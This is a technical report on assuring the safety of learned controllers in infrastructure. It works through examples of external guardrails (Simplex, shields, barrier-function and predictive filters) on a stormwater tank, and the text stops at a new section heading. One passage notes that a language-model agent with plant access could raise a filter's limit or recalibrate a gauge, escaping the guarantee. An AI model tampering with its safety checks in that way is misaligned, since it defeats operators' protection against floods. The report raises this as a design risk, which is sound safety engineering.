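# Safety assurance for learned controllers in critical infrastructure

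## What learned controllers do in infrastructure and what must be shown about them

Power grids, water works, gas plants and cooling systems depend on controllers, which are devices or programs that take a measurement, compare it with what the operators want, and move a valve, breaker or pump accordingly. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the rule that turns the measurement into the movement. A learned controller instead gets its rule from training on recorded data or simulated experience. The physical system being controlled, such as a grid or a distillation column, is called the plant. The hardware and software that monitor and move it are called operational technology (OT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes OT from office computing because OT logic acts directly on the physical world, so a fault can halt production,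 damage the environment or endanger lives.

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that a controller keeps its plant within safe limits. An engineer assessing a controller with hand-written rules can start by reading them, but a trained neural network has only weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and the engineer learns very little from reading those.

### A tank, its pumps and a maximum level

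A stormwater tank is about the simplest plant that has all the difficulties. Rain runs off the streets into the tank, pumps lift the water out to a river, and the level must not pass a maximum. Joo, Jeong and Kang (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Real-Time Pump Operation in Rainwater Pumping Stations*, give figures for the Gasan station in Seoul. Its basin is empty at a level of 4.7 m and holds 1,000 m³ at 5.8 m, 4,452 m³ at 7 m, 8,105 m³ at 8 m and 16,000 m³ at 10 m, the last level in their table. This report takes 10 m as the limit. Three of the station's five pumps move 100 m³ a minute each, and a fourth moves 170. The station's existing rule switches the pumps on one by one as the level rises from 6.2 to 6.6 m, and off one by one as it falls from 5.9 to 5.5 m.

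The physics is bookkeeping:

volume at the next step = volume now + step length × (inflow − pumped flow)

The basin can hold 7,895 m³ between the 8 m level and the 10 m limit. If a storm brings in 200 m³ a minute more than the pumps remove, the water rises from 8 m to the limit in a little under 40 minutes, so a controller can only prevent this by acting before then.

Control runs as a loop. A gauge measures the level, the controller computes a command, the pumps respond, the level changes, and the gauge measures again. *Deep reinforcement learning for the real time control of stormwater systems* (Mullapudi, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) calls the measurements at time t the state s, the command the action a, and the rule that chooses the action from the state the policy π. The Gasan switching rule, though short, is also a policy in this sense.

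### Four ways to put learning into the loop

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that come with the right answer. At the tank, the examples might be past rainfall and the inflow that followed, and the result is a forecaster, which does not control the pumps. The forecast goes to an optimiser, usually model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly solves an optimisation over a model of the plant's near future. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds an MPC controller for two pumping stations with seven pumps in eastern China, as a benchmark for the paper's own, different system. Every 10 minutes the controller simulates the next 30 under candidate pump plans, picks the plan with the least flooding and overflow, and carries out only its first step. The benchmark used error-free rain forecasts, which no operator has. A learned forecaster would take their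 place, and its forecasts would contain errors. One way to allow for these errors is a chance constraint, which requires the plan to respect the limits with a stated probability, not just under a single forecast. *Chance-constrained Stochastic MPC of Astlingen Urban Drainage Benchmark Network* (2020) applies this method to a drainage network.

A supervised model can also replace the hydraulic simulator inside the optimiser. *Graph neural network-based surrogate modelling for real-time hydraulic prediction* (2024) describes a network that predicts flows and levels from past states and future boundary conditions, with physical constraints built into its structure. Alternatively, the model can imitate an existing controller, without an optimiser. Engineers log what the old controller did in each state and train the new one to do the same. The weakness is that the log covers only states that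 occurred under the old controller. If the old controller never let the water in the tank reach 9 m, the log has no example of what to do at that level.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no right answers, only a score. The learner tries actions, receives a reward after each, and shifts towards whatever earns more over time. In the version that Mullapudi and colleagues use, the learner keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

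q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and α sets how far one new experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Joo, Jeong and Kang chose 0.4, so a reward four steps after the next one has less than 3% of its weight. During training the learner also takes random actions, often half the time at first and 1% of the time later, in case one of them turns out better. Mullapudi and colleagues think it imprudent to let a computer learn by making mistakes on a real watershed, so they train on simulated storms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) also trains the learner only on simulation data, and the finished policy sets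 pump speeds. The policy for Gasan chooses among six pump combinations, with a reward that weighs a low water level against the wear of switching pumps.

If the tank empties into a second station downstream and each station has its own policy, the two policies are coupled. The upstream station's outflow is the downstream station's inflow, so the upstream policy may keep its own tank empty by filling the neighbour's, unless the reward covers both. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several policies in one shared environment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence* (Fu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reservoirs, with decisions made locally at each one. *Comparing Approaches to Distributed Control of Fluid Systems based on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) treats pumps and valves as the agents, and distinguishes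 a centralised form, in which every agent has information about the whole system, from a decentralised one, in which agents have limited information. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026), a common compromise is to use global information in training and local observations in operation.

A large language model (LLM) used to control the tank has weights that its developers trained mostly on text. Written instructions adapt it to the job by giving it the sewer layout, the operating manual and the current readings. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys such systems and argues for using the model as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes, the model returns a parameter, such as a target level, and a fast conventional controller holds the plant to it in between. If heavy rain is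 due in an hour, the model might propose lowering the target from 7 m to 5.8 m.

Tian and colleagues' system is close to this, though its output is a choice of pumps rather than a level. One LLM module collects official weather warnings every 10 minutes and turns them into structured data. Another combines these with sensor readings and local operating knowledge to recommend whether to start pumping early, and with which pumps. A gate allows the recommendation to take effect only if rain is forecast within the hour and either rainfall is rising or the water is already high. Otherwise, the stations' ordinary level-triggered rules stay in control.

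| Design at the tank | What training uses | Output | What lies between output and pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised forecaster | Past rainfall and inflow | Inflow forecast | Optimiser, then pump controller |
| Supervised imitator | Logged decisions of an existing controller | Pump command | Pump drive only |
| RL policy | Simulated storms and a reward | Pump speed or combination | Pump drive only |
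| MARL policies | Joint simulation of linked stations | One command per station | Each station's pump drive |
| LLM supervisor | Text, with written instructions added later | Level setpoint | Conventional level controller |

The groups overlap. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning (RL) as a branch of machine learning and lists the training of LLMs among its recent successes. One site can also use several kinds of learning. *Enhancing Stormwater Management through Machine Learning-based Real-time Prediction and Control*, a dissertation on flood-prone Norfolk, Virginia, forecasts groundwater with supervised learning and explores RL for operating the drainage. "Multi-agent" refers to the number of controllers making decisions, regardless of how they learned. Bahrpeyma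 and Reichelt note that the applied literature uses "agent" for both a learned control policy and a conversational role in a team of language models. Tian and colleagues call their framework multi-agent, but it contains two LLM modules in sequence and no multi-agent RL. A claim such as "multi-agent controllers are harder to audit" therefore means little unless it specifies the design.

The table also omits some possible arrangements. An engineer could let an RL policy propose setpoints or an LLM drive the pumps, and either change would alter the safety argument more than a change of learning method might.

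### Layers, setpoints and the independent trip

Industrial sites arrange their control equipment in layers, which are usually described using the Purdue model. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, still treats the model as widely accepted and uses it to show where each kind of AI fits. Level 0 is the field equipment, such as the tank's level gauge and pumps. Level 1 holds the local controllers, typically programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small, rugged computers. In the tank example, a PLC would run the 6.2 m rule. At level 2, an operator watches the process on a screen and can intervene. Level 3 supervises the whole site and stores its history. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where people plan maintenance and budgets.

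A learned controller that moves an actuator acts at the bottom of this stack, so if it commands the pumps off at 9 m, they go off. A learned controller that proposes a setpoint gives a target to a simpler controller below it, which moves the actuator. Bloor and colleagues make the same distinction in the process industries, where regulatory control holds temperatures and levels at their setpoints, and setpoint scheduling, a layer above, chooses those setpoints, usually for economic reasons.

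Setpoints leave more time to catch a bad decision and make checking easier, since a one-line rule can reject any target outside, say, 5 to 7 m, but they do not make a bad decision harmless. A level controller told to hold 9.8 m will do so, leaving the basin roughly 790 m³ of spare capacity, about four minutes of the storm described above. Stale targets are a less obvious problem. Du and Chan model a failed call to the LLM as a lost message, after which the last setpoint stays in force. If that setpoint is 7 m, left over from a dry afternoon, when 5.8 m was wanted, the basin meets the storm with 3,452 m³ less free space, or some 17 minutes less warning.

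The safety instrumented system (SIS) sits outside the control loop. *Functional safety*, a page by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes such a system as sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition and final elements, such as valves, that bring about a safe state. For the tank, it could be a float switch at 9.5 m, wired to its own relay, that opens an emergency gate whatever the controller is commanding. Engineers call this response a trip, and in many plants it means shutting down. But rain would keep filling a storm tank after a shutdown, and stopping the pumps would be the worst possible response, so someone has to work out what the safe state is before any system can fall back on it.

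Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows the fuller set of layers in the process industry's safety standard, from process design through basic control, alarms and instrumented trips to mechanical protection and emergency response. A learned controller usually takes over part of the basic control layer. The later layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. Further HSE guidance warns of common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several protections at once, and recommends diverse technology, independent utilities and physical separation. For example, if the learned controller and the trip share one level gauge, a stuck gauge gives both the same wrong reading.

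A learned controller can also affect how often a protective system has to act. HSE uses probability of failure on demand to measure protective systems that seldom have to act, and failures per hour for those in frequent or continuous use. A controller that runs the tank close to the limit to save pumping places more demands on the float switch, so the tank floods more often even though the switch is as reliable as before. A shield, which checks each proposed command at run time and replaces any that fail the check, can reduce these demands, but it usually belongs to the control layer and is no substitute for the independent trip.

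### Auditability, the place of safety, and change

These designs differ in three ways that matter to whoever must sign off on the tank: whether an outsider can audit the decisions, where the safety comes from, and what happens when the plant or its surroundings change.

People use "auditable" for at least four different things. The weakest is a record. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and any of the designs above can supply them. Reproduction asks for more: feed the logged inputs in again and get the logged command out. A neural network with frozen weights and no random sampling should manage this. An LLM often will not, because its engineers usually build in randomness, as the agencies point out, and because a supplier may have replaced the model since. (Conventional methods are not automatically better here. The MPC benchmark of Tian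 and colleagues searches for its plans with particle swarm optimisation, a randomised method, so an auditor would need the random seed.)

Explanation means giving the reason for a particular decision. The agencies separate explainability, which concerns why a system made one decision, from transparency, which concerns how the system works as a whole. Tian and colleagues require their LLM to attach a rationale to every recommendation. An auditor can read the rationale but can't tell from it alone whether it describes what actually produced the recommendation. Prediction means knowing what the controller would do in a case that is in no log, such as 8.5 m with one pump out of service. It is the most demanding sense and the one that safety most needs. A person can look up the answer in the Gasan rule, but for a network someone must either run the case, which settles only that case, or prove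 something about the network.

Predictability and explanation do not always occur together in practice. A frozen RL policy can be perfectly reproducible even though no one has explained its decisions, and an LLM that gives pages of reasons can still behave unexpectedly later.

A learned controller's safety can be built in or come from an external guardrail. Built-in safety lies in the controller's own training, structure or instructions. Examples are a reward that penalises high water and the design that Bloor and colleagues describe, in which the policy network contains the structure of a standard industrial controller. An external guardrail limits what reaches the plant, whatever the controller outputs. It can be a cap on setpoints, a shield, a fallback controller that takes over, or the float switch. The same rule can be either kind, depending on where it is placed. "Never hold the level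 above 8 m" is built-in safety as a line in an LLM's prompt and an external guardrail as a line of code after the model. The two need different evidence, because the prompt depends on how reliably the model follows it, while the code depends on how reliably the gauge and the pump work.

Non-stationarity is change over time, beyond noise, in the plant, its disturbances or the other controllers. A controller trained on varied storms can cope with ordinary variation between storms, but problems start when the pattern of variation itself changes. This can happen at the tank in four ways.

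- The disturbances change. A new car park upstream sends water down faster, or cloudbursts grow heavier than any in the training data.
- The equipment ages, breaks or gets an alteration. Mullapudi and colleagues name pipe blockages, sensor breakdowns and valve failures as ordinary events in real watersheds.
- Other controllers adapt. The upstream station retrains its policy, and the downstream tank sees a new inflow pattern although neither the weather nor the pipes have changed.
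- The controller itself changes, through retraining, an edited prompt or a supplier's new model version.

The last of these is a problem for the evidence as well as the plant. Ten years of good operation is evidence only about the version that operated. An RL controller that keeps learning in service produces a new version with every update, and an operator creates one by rewording a prompt.

Model mismatch, the gap between the real plant and the simulator used in training, is a separate problem that exists from the first day of operation. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within a known model, such as a pump capacity known only to within 5%, from uncertainty about whether the model has the right form. Varying the simulator's parameters addresses the first kind but not the second, which includes cases such as a pipe that the simulator omits.

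### Why a good average is not safety

Most learned controllers train towards an average. Bloor and colleagues write the control problem as one of finding the policy that minimises expected total cost, subject to a condition on the state at each time t:

P(state at time t is within limits) ≥ 1 − δ

The expected cost measures performance. The condition is much closer to what people mean by safety, and the two can rank controllers in opposite orders. Suppose two controllers each face 100 storms (the numbers are invented). The first lets the tank peak at 9 m every time. The second holds the peak to 6.8 m in 99 storms, but in the last one the tank reaches 10 m and floods a street. The second controller has a far better average peak, about 6.83 m, but it is the only one that caused a flood.

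Adding the limit to the training does not ensure safety if the limit applies only to an average. Bloor and colleagues observe that the standard framework for constrained RL satisfies constraints in expectation, which they consider typically insufficient for engineering systems. In the invented example, the flooding controller would meet a requirement that the average peak stay below 7 m, but the safe one would not.

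A probability at each step can also mislead. If δ is 0.001, the tank must be within limits 99.9% of the time. With a decision every 10 minutes, there are 52,560 steps in a year, so the condition allows about 53 of them outside the limits. Those 53 would probably cluster in the few storms that the tank was built to handle.

An assessor therefore wants evidence of how a named version of a named design behaves in rare states and under change. The available kinds of evidence cannot replace one another. A mathematical proof covers every state in a stated set, provided the real plant behaves as the proof assumes. Tests on the plant itself do not need that assumption, but they cover only the storms that occurred during testing. A simulator can supply thousands of storms, including some too rare to wait for, but it runs them on a model of the plant. Studies of logs and explanations help show whether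 a controller can be audited but may reveal little about flooding. Field deployments and incident records describe real systems in use, but there are few cases and operators choose which to publish. Regulators' judgements show what an accountable body will accept, but they depend on all the other kinds of evidence. A safety case must combine these into an argument that one system is safe enough for one use in one environment.

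Bahrpeyma and Reichelt record evidence in a way that deserves wider use. They grade reported performance separately from the setting in which it was obtained, which may be a concept, a simulation, physical hardware or something close to production. They list formal guarantees in another column, where an entry requires a result that establishes the property under explicit assumptions, and good test scores do not qualify, however many there are.

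## Proofs about guardrails outside the controller

Proving anything about a neural network with thousands of weights is hard, and a large language model has billions. Engineers can instead prove that an external guardrail, which can be much simpler, stops every command that could lead to harm. They then need no proof about the network itself. Four versions of this approach dominate the literature, and they differ mainly in how the guardrail identifies dangerous commands.

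A small tank is enough to compare them. Its limit is 5.0 m and its level is 4.6 m. In the worst case that the designer allows for, inflow adds 0.4 m per control step. The pump can remove anything from 0 to 0.5 m per step, and the learned controller proposes 0.2. (The numbers are invented, and simpler than Gasan's because the walls are vertical.)

### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

The oldest of the four, the Simplex architecture, was a response to a problem with software upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factories that kept outdated control software because people were afraid to change it. In one anecdote, a research department improves yield and quality on a pilot plant, but the line manager does not want the change because the technician who wrote the old programs has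 left and the last attempt to modify them shut down the whole process. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not help, because identical copies share the same design errors. Voting also creates an upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings the system down.

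Simplex instead runs two different controllers, a complex one that performs well and a simple one that engineers trust. Their outputs may differ, provided that both controllers meet the same requirements on the plant's state. Sha and colleagues divide plant states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs), and hazardous states, which are neither. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state.

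*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a switching rule. The system rejects any command that might take the plant outside its stability margin and accepts every other command without proof that it is a good one. Sha gives the working example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight controller should stay within the range of conditions that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

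In the tank example, the trusted controller could be "pump at full power". Full pumping lowers the level by 0.5 m per step and inflow raises it by at most 0.4 m, so full pumping can hold the level from any starting point up to 5.0 m. Simplex therefore only has to check whether the next level could exceed 5.0 m. A proposal to pump 0.2 m passes from 4.6 m, where the next level is at most 4.8 m, and from 4.8 m, where it is at most 5.0 m. From 5.0 m, the level could reach 5.2 m, so Simplex discards the proposal and pumps at full power, which brings the level down to 4.9 m or lower.

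### Shields computed from written rules

Finding the region from which a plant can still recover was easy here, but it soon becomes difficult with more rules. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute this region automatically from rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".

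Their worked example is a hot-water tank of 100 litres. It must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the inlet valve opens or closes, it must keep its new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The engineers do not know how the heater's energy use depends on the level, which is what the reinforcement learner has to find out. They do know that outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second and that inflow is between 1 and 2 when the valve is open. The computation then has four steps:

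1. Translate the rules into an automaton, a finite chart of states in which every forbidden sequence of events ends in an error state.
2. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, that covers everything the plant might do. With 50 litres in the tank and the valve open, for example, the level a second later is somewhere between 50 and 52.
3. Combine the two into a game. The controller chooses valve positions, and the environment chooses any plant behaviour that the abstraction allows. For this tank, the game has 602 states.
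4. Find the winning region, which contains the states from which the controller can avoid the error for ever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the game in this region.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 95 litres, opening it would do no harm in the next second, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds. Water could flow in at up to 2 litres a second, possibly with no outflow, which could bring the tank to 101 litres.

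A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. In the first arrangement, also called action masking, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. Engineers have used this on a real motorway. In the second, the shield checks the learner's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. This also works with a finished controller that no longer learns, and the controller need not be designed with the shield in mind. During training, however, if the learner receives the replacement's reward for its own unsafe choice, unsafe choices can become part of its best policy because they carry no penalty. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing such choices, but find that this still doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, even if the controller has a clean record while using it.

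They prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, and that the plant can break the rules only after doing something the abstraction ruled out. The shield also interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some plant consistent with the abstraction could turn that action into a violation.

### A margin that may shrink only so fast

A finite game suits valves and switches, but levels, temperatures and grid frequencies vary continuously, and the usual tool for these is a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Let h be a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the tank, h is the margin, 5.0 minus the level. Nagumo showed that a system that starts inside the safe set stays there if and only if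 h is never falling when it equals zero.

That condition applies only at the boundary. The modern version extends it to the whole safe set:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the limit, the margin may shrink quickly. Close to the limit it must shrink slowly, and at the limit it must stop shrinking. With discrete steps, and letting the margin shrink by at most a quarter per step, the condition for the tank is:

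next margin ≥ ¾ × present margin

The present margin is 0.4 m, so the next one must be at least 0.3 m and the next level at most 4.7 m. With the worst inflow, the level will be 4.6 + 0.4 − pumping, which means pumping at least 0.3. The filter raises the proposal from 0.2 to 0.3 and leaves alone any proposal that is already higher. In general, the filter requires:

pumping ≥ 0.4 − margin/4

In plants with many inputs, the guardrail at this step has to solve a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one. With one pump, the guardrail only has to take the larger of two numbers.

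Simplex let the same proposal through. The barrier intervenes earlier and changes the command less. If the controller keeps proposing 0.2 under the worst inflow, the level rises to 4.7, then 4.775, then 4.83 m, and approaches 5.0 m without reaching it.

### Looking several steps ahead

So far the pump has responded instantly. Now suppose that its setting can change by only 0.1 per step, that it is running at 0.2, and that the level is 4.8 m. Keeping it at 0.2 gives a level of at most 5.0 m, which is within the limit. At the following step, however, the pump can reach only 0.3, and the level may rise to 5.1 m. A check of only the next level would therefore pass a command that makes overflow unavoidable in the worst case.

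The margin is also no longer a valid barrier function, because the definition requires every state to have some available command that satisfies the condition. The designer would have to find a new function that depends on both the level and the pump's speed. For a large plant, finding it may be the hardest part.

A predictive safety filter uses MPC to search for a safe course of action while the plant is running. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), by Wabersich and Zeilinger, helped establish the method. Like any MPC controller, the filter replans at every step. It looks for a short plan that begins as close as possible to the proposed command, respects the limits throughout, and ends in a state where a known controller can keep the plant safe. If it finds no new plan, it can continue with the rest of the previous one.

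With the slow pump, no safe plan begins at 0.2. The nearest safe plan pumps 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, which takes the level to at most 4.95, 5.0 and 4.95 m. The filter therefore changes 0.2 to 0.25.

### Why the proof covers any controller

A set of states is forward invariant if the plant, once inside, never leaves. Ames and colleagues state the central theorem for control barrier functions roughly as follows. If h is a control barrier function and its gradient is nowhere zero on the boundary, then any Lipschitz continuous controller whose commands always satisfy the barrier condition makes the safe set forward invariant. (Lipschitz continuous means that the command changes by no more than a fixed multiple of any change in the state, which rules out jumps.)

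The proof for the tank is short. The margin starts at zero or more. Whenever it is zero or more, its value at the next step is at least three quarters of its current value, so it can never become negative.

Those two lines don't depend on where the proposal came from. It could come from a network with 50 weights, a language model or a random number generator, because only the filter's output reaches the pump, and that output always satisfies the condition. Sha makes the same point with a pump that delivers painkillers when a patient presses a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does.

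Ames and colleagues also prove a converse, that if some control law keeps a closed and bounded safe set invariant and the same condition on the gradient holds, then h is a control barrier function on that set. The method therefore does not rule out plants that another method could keep safe.

A language model that moves a setpoint from 5 to 7 m in a single message is not Lipschitz continuous, so the continuous-time theorem does not apply to it directly. The two-line version does not require continuity, but it covers only the moments when the filter checks, so the designer must account separately for what happens to the water between checks.

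What the proof covers also depends on where the filter sits. Du and Chan want every output of the language model to pass through a safety filter before it takes effect. If the filter checks pump commands, the proof covers the language model, the level controller below it and any mismatch between them. If it checks only setpoints, the level controller becomes part of the plant, and the proof has to account for how far the water overshoots its target. Du and Chan also propose treating the model's wrong answers as a disturbance that stays below a given size with a given probability, and then showing that the plant tolerates it. They call this a design template, not a theorem. It requires a bound on the language model's errors, which seems much harder to obtain than a bound on rainfall.

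*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that receive information about the world only as text. Its guardrail has a monitor that checks whether a proposed action keeps the system recoverable and a fallback policy that supplies a replacement if it doesn't. The same guardrail can be used with different language models without access to their weights. However, nobody has written down the equations linking an agent's text to its consequences, so Pandya and colleagues train the monitor and the fallback by reinforcement learning, starting from a small language model. This training only approximates the safe set, so the safety proof no longer holds, and the evidence for the guardrail comes from simulated driving and shopping.

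### What the proof assumes

Now let the true inflow be 0.5 m per step while the filter still uses 0.4. The controller keeps proposing 0.2.

| Step | Level before (m) | Pumping the filter requires (m) | Level after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 0.30 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 0.35 | 4.95 |
| 3 | 4.95 | 0.39 | 5.06 |

The tank overflows at the third step, although full pumping would have held the level at 4.6 m throughout. The filter works as designed and the proof is valid, but the proof assumes a false bound on the disturbance.

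If the walls were higher, the level would keep rising until it settled at 5.4 m. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under disturbances, an enlarged version of the safe set stays invariant. Here the enlargement is the error in the inflow divided by the permitted rate of shrinking, or 0.1 ÷ ¼ = 0.4 m. A designer who cannot rule out the extra 0.1 can design the filter for an inflow of 0.5, or keep 0.4 and set the filter's limit to 4.6 m. An inflow of 0.6 exceeds the pump's capacity, and if it lasts, no filter can prevent the overflow.

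The first step gave a warning, because the filter's model predicted a level of at most 4.7 m and the gauge read 4.8 m. A monitor that compared the two and switched to full pumping on the mismatch would have held the level at 4.8 m. This check matters even more for the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues compute. Their game counts any observation that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work where the abstraction holds. If this rule is taken literally, the shield permits every action from then on. An operator would do better to treat the first such observation as an alarm and hand over to the fallback controller.

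The plant model can fail much as the inflow bound can. If the filter orders 0.3 and a partly blocked pump delivers 0.2, the level reaches 4.8 m, as it did with the extra rain. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back towards states where the original filter works. This helps after a brief disturbance, though the tank may already have flooded by then. Other work tries to include the uncertainty in the guarantee itself. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) does this for uncertain plant models, and *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) does it for neural network models. The guarantee then assumes that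 the estimate of the model's uncertainty is correct, rather than the model itself.

The proof also assumes that the measured level is the real one. If the gauge sticks at 4.6 m, the filter requires an outflow of 0.3 m at every step while the worst inflow adds 0.4 m. The tank then passes 5.0 m at the fifth step, although the log shows a constant level and the filter working correctly. A gauge that reads 0.2 m too low is less serious, since it in effect raises the limit to 5.2 m. Sha and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that the states of the plant must be observable.

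The guarantee requires that a safe action always exist. If a fault cuts the pump's maximum to 0.35, the filter can meet its condition only up to 4.8 m, and above that no command is permitted. Full pumping also can no longer keep up with the assumed inflow, so no level is safe against a storm of unlimited length. If the designer can bound the storm's length, part of the guarantee may be recoverable. Blocking the command and doing nothing does not solve this problem. Pandya and colleagues criticise existing language-model guardrails for taking that approach, since a driving agent that refuses to steer can cause a crash.

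A check must also finish before the command takes effect. A storm tank controlled in ten-minute steps leaves plenty of time for this, but a mobile network may not. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, express the requirement as a time budget in which deciding, checking and enforcing must together fit within one control period, which for some radio controllers is between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The methods differ a good deal in how much computation they need. A computed shield looks up its answer, the barrier filter solves a small problem, and a predictive filter has to search for a whole plan.

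Sha also requires that faults in the untrusted part be unable to corrupt the trusted part. The theorem covers only what the controller does through the filter. A language-model agent with access to the plant's computers might also change the filter's limit from 5.0 to 6.0 m or recalibrate the gauge, and no invariance proof covers either action. Sha's collaborators planned to put the trusted controller on separate programmable hardware, where operating-system faults could not affect it.

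### Several shields on one resource

Each of these assumptions can hold for every controller separately but fail when the controllers operate together. For example, suppose two copies of the tank, A and B, each have their own pump and barrier filter but share an electricity supply that can support a total of 0.8 m of pumping per step. The worst inflow at each tank is 0.4 m per step, so an even split would let both pumps keep up.

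Tank A's controller proposes 0.5, and A's filter allows it because more pumping is always safe for A. That leaves 0.3 for B, whose level is 4.9 m. B's filter requires 0.375, but the pump delivers only 0.3, so the level rises to 5.0 m. At the next step the filter requires 0.4, the pump again delivers only 0.3, and B overflows at 5.1 m. A's level falls throughout. Both proofs were valid, but B's relied on pumping capacity that A's controller was allowed to use.

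A centralised shield avoids this by checking the joint command against the joint state. At the two tanks, it would hold A back and leave B the 0.4 it needs. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of tanks. If one hot-water tank gives a game of 602 states, two together can give up to 362,404, and four up to about 131 billion. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports that centralised shielding was not feasible for its examples with four agents.

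The same paper therefore also uses factored shields, each of which guards only part of the state space. They prevented all collisions in its four grid worlds (simple simulated mazes), and they scale better with the number of agents. The division has to account for what the agents share. Giving each tank its own shield, as a water engineer might, would miss the electricity supply that both tanks share.

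*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses assume-guarantee reasoning, which earlier work had applied to multi-agent systems but not to shielding. Each agent's shield relies on stated guarantees about the other agents, whose own shields enforce them. Suppose each tank's shield guarantees that the tank never pumps more than 0.4. Each tank then always has 0.4 available, which is enough to hold its level even at the limit, so both proofs are valid again without a joint game. This wastes some capacity, because A may not use the spare 0.1 even when B's pump is idle.

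Distributed Simplex applies the older architecture to the same problem. In Belter and Głąbowski's summary, each agent runs its own safety mechanism, and the safety of the whole system follows from how the local guarantees interact. This requires proving considerably more than a single tank's margin. It also assumes that someone designed the mechanisms to work together, which may not be true when controllers come from different suppliers.

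### Decisions that expire

Mobile networks already have this problem. Open RAN (O-RAN), an architecture for radio networks with open interfaces, lets operators run control applications from independent developers side by side. These applications may adjust the same parameters for different purposes. Existing methods for handling the conflicts mostly follow fixed rules, and some undo a change only after performance has dropped.

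Belter and Głąbowski argue that checking each decision when a controller makes it is insufficient, even if the check is perfect. In their example, an energy controller detects little traffic and decides to switch off a carrier, one of the radio channels. The decision passes its check, but before it takes effect, another controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The conditions that justified the decision no longer hold, even though the check was correct.

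They propose attaching to each decision the assumptions it relies on and the resources it shares, and rechecking both until the decision takes effect. If something has changed, an assurance layer can modify, delay or reject the action, or reverse it if it has already happened. In the example, the carrier stays on at reduced power. Comparing every pair of controllers would take many checks, since 20 controllers make 190 pairs, so the layer uses a map of dependencies to check only the controllers connected to the decision.

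The hard part is knowing which assumptions a learned controller's decision relied on. Belter and Głąbowski propose identifying them by combining the operator's own rules, a record of conditions at the time of the decision, partial explanations of the model, and experience of when its past decisions went well. They accept that the resulting list may be incomplete, and suggest that a decision with poorly known assumptions should stand only while surrounding conditions remain unchanged. They have not yet tested the scheme in experiments, and it offers no guarantee comparable to an invariance theorem.

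The argument matters more the longer a decision stays in force. A filter that rechecks every pump command has a gap of one step, while a language model's setpoint may last for many steps. Suppose an upstream station gets approval for a high discharge at noon, when the tank below it is nearly empty. At two, the discharge is still running, but the tank is now filling from the streets it serves. Only another check against the downstream level would reveal the problem, and it would have to come early because a water operator cannot call back water that has already gone downstream, whereas a network operator can switch a carrier back on.

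## Proofs about the controller itself

A proof about a guardrail holds for any controller behind it, so it shows nothing specific about the controller. Some plants have no guardrail, and in others the guardrail relies on a model that may be wrong. In either case, the engineer wants a proof about the learned controller, and what can be proved depends heavily on how the controller learned.

### Networks that copy an optimiser

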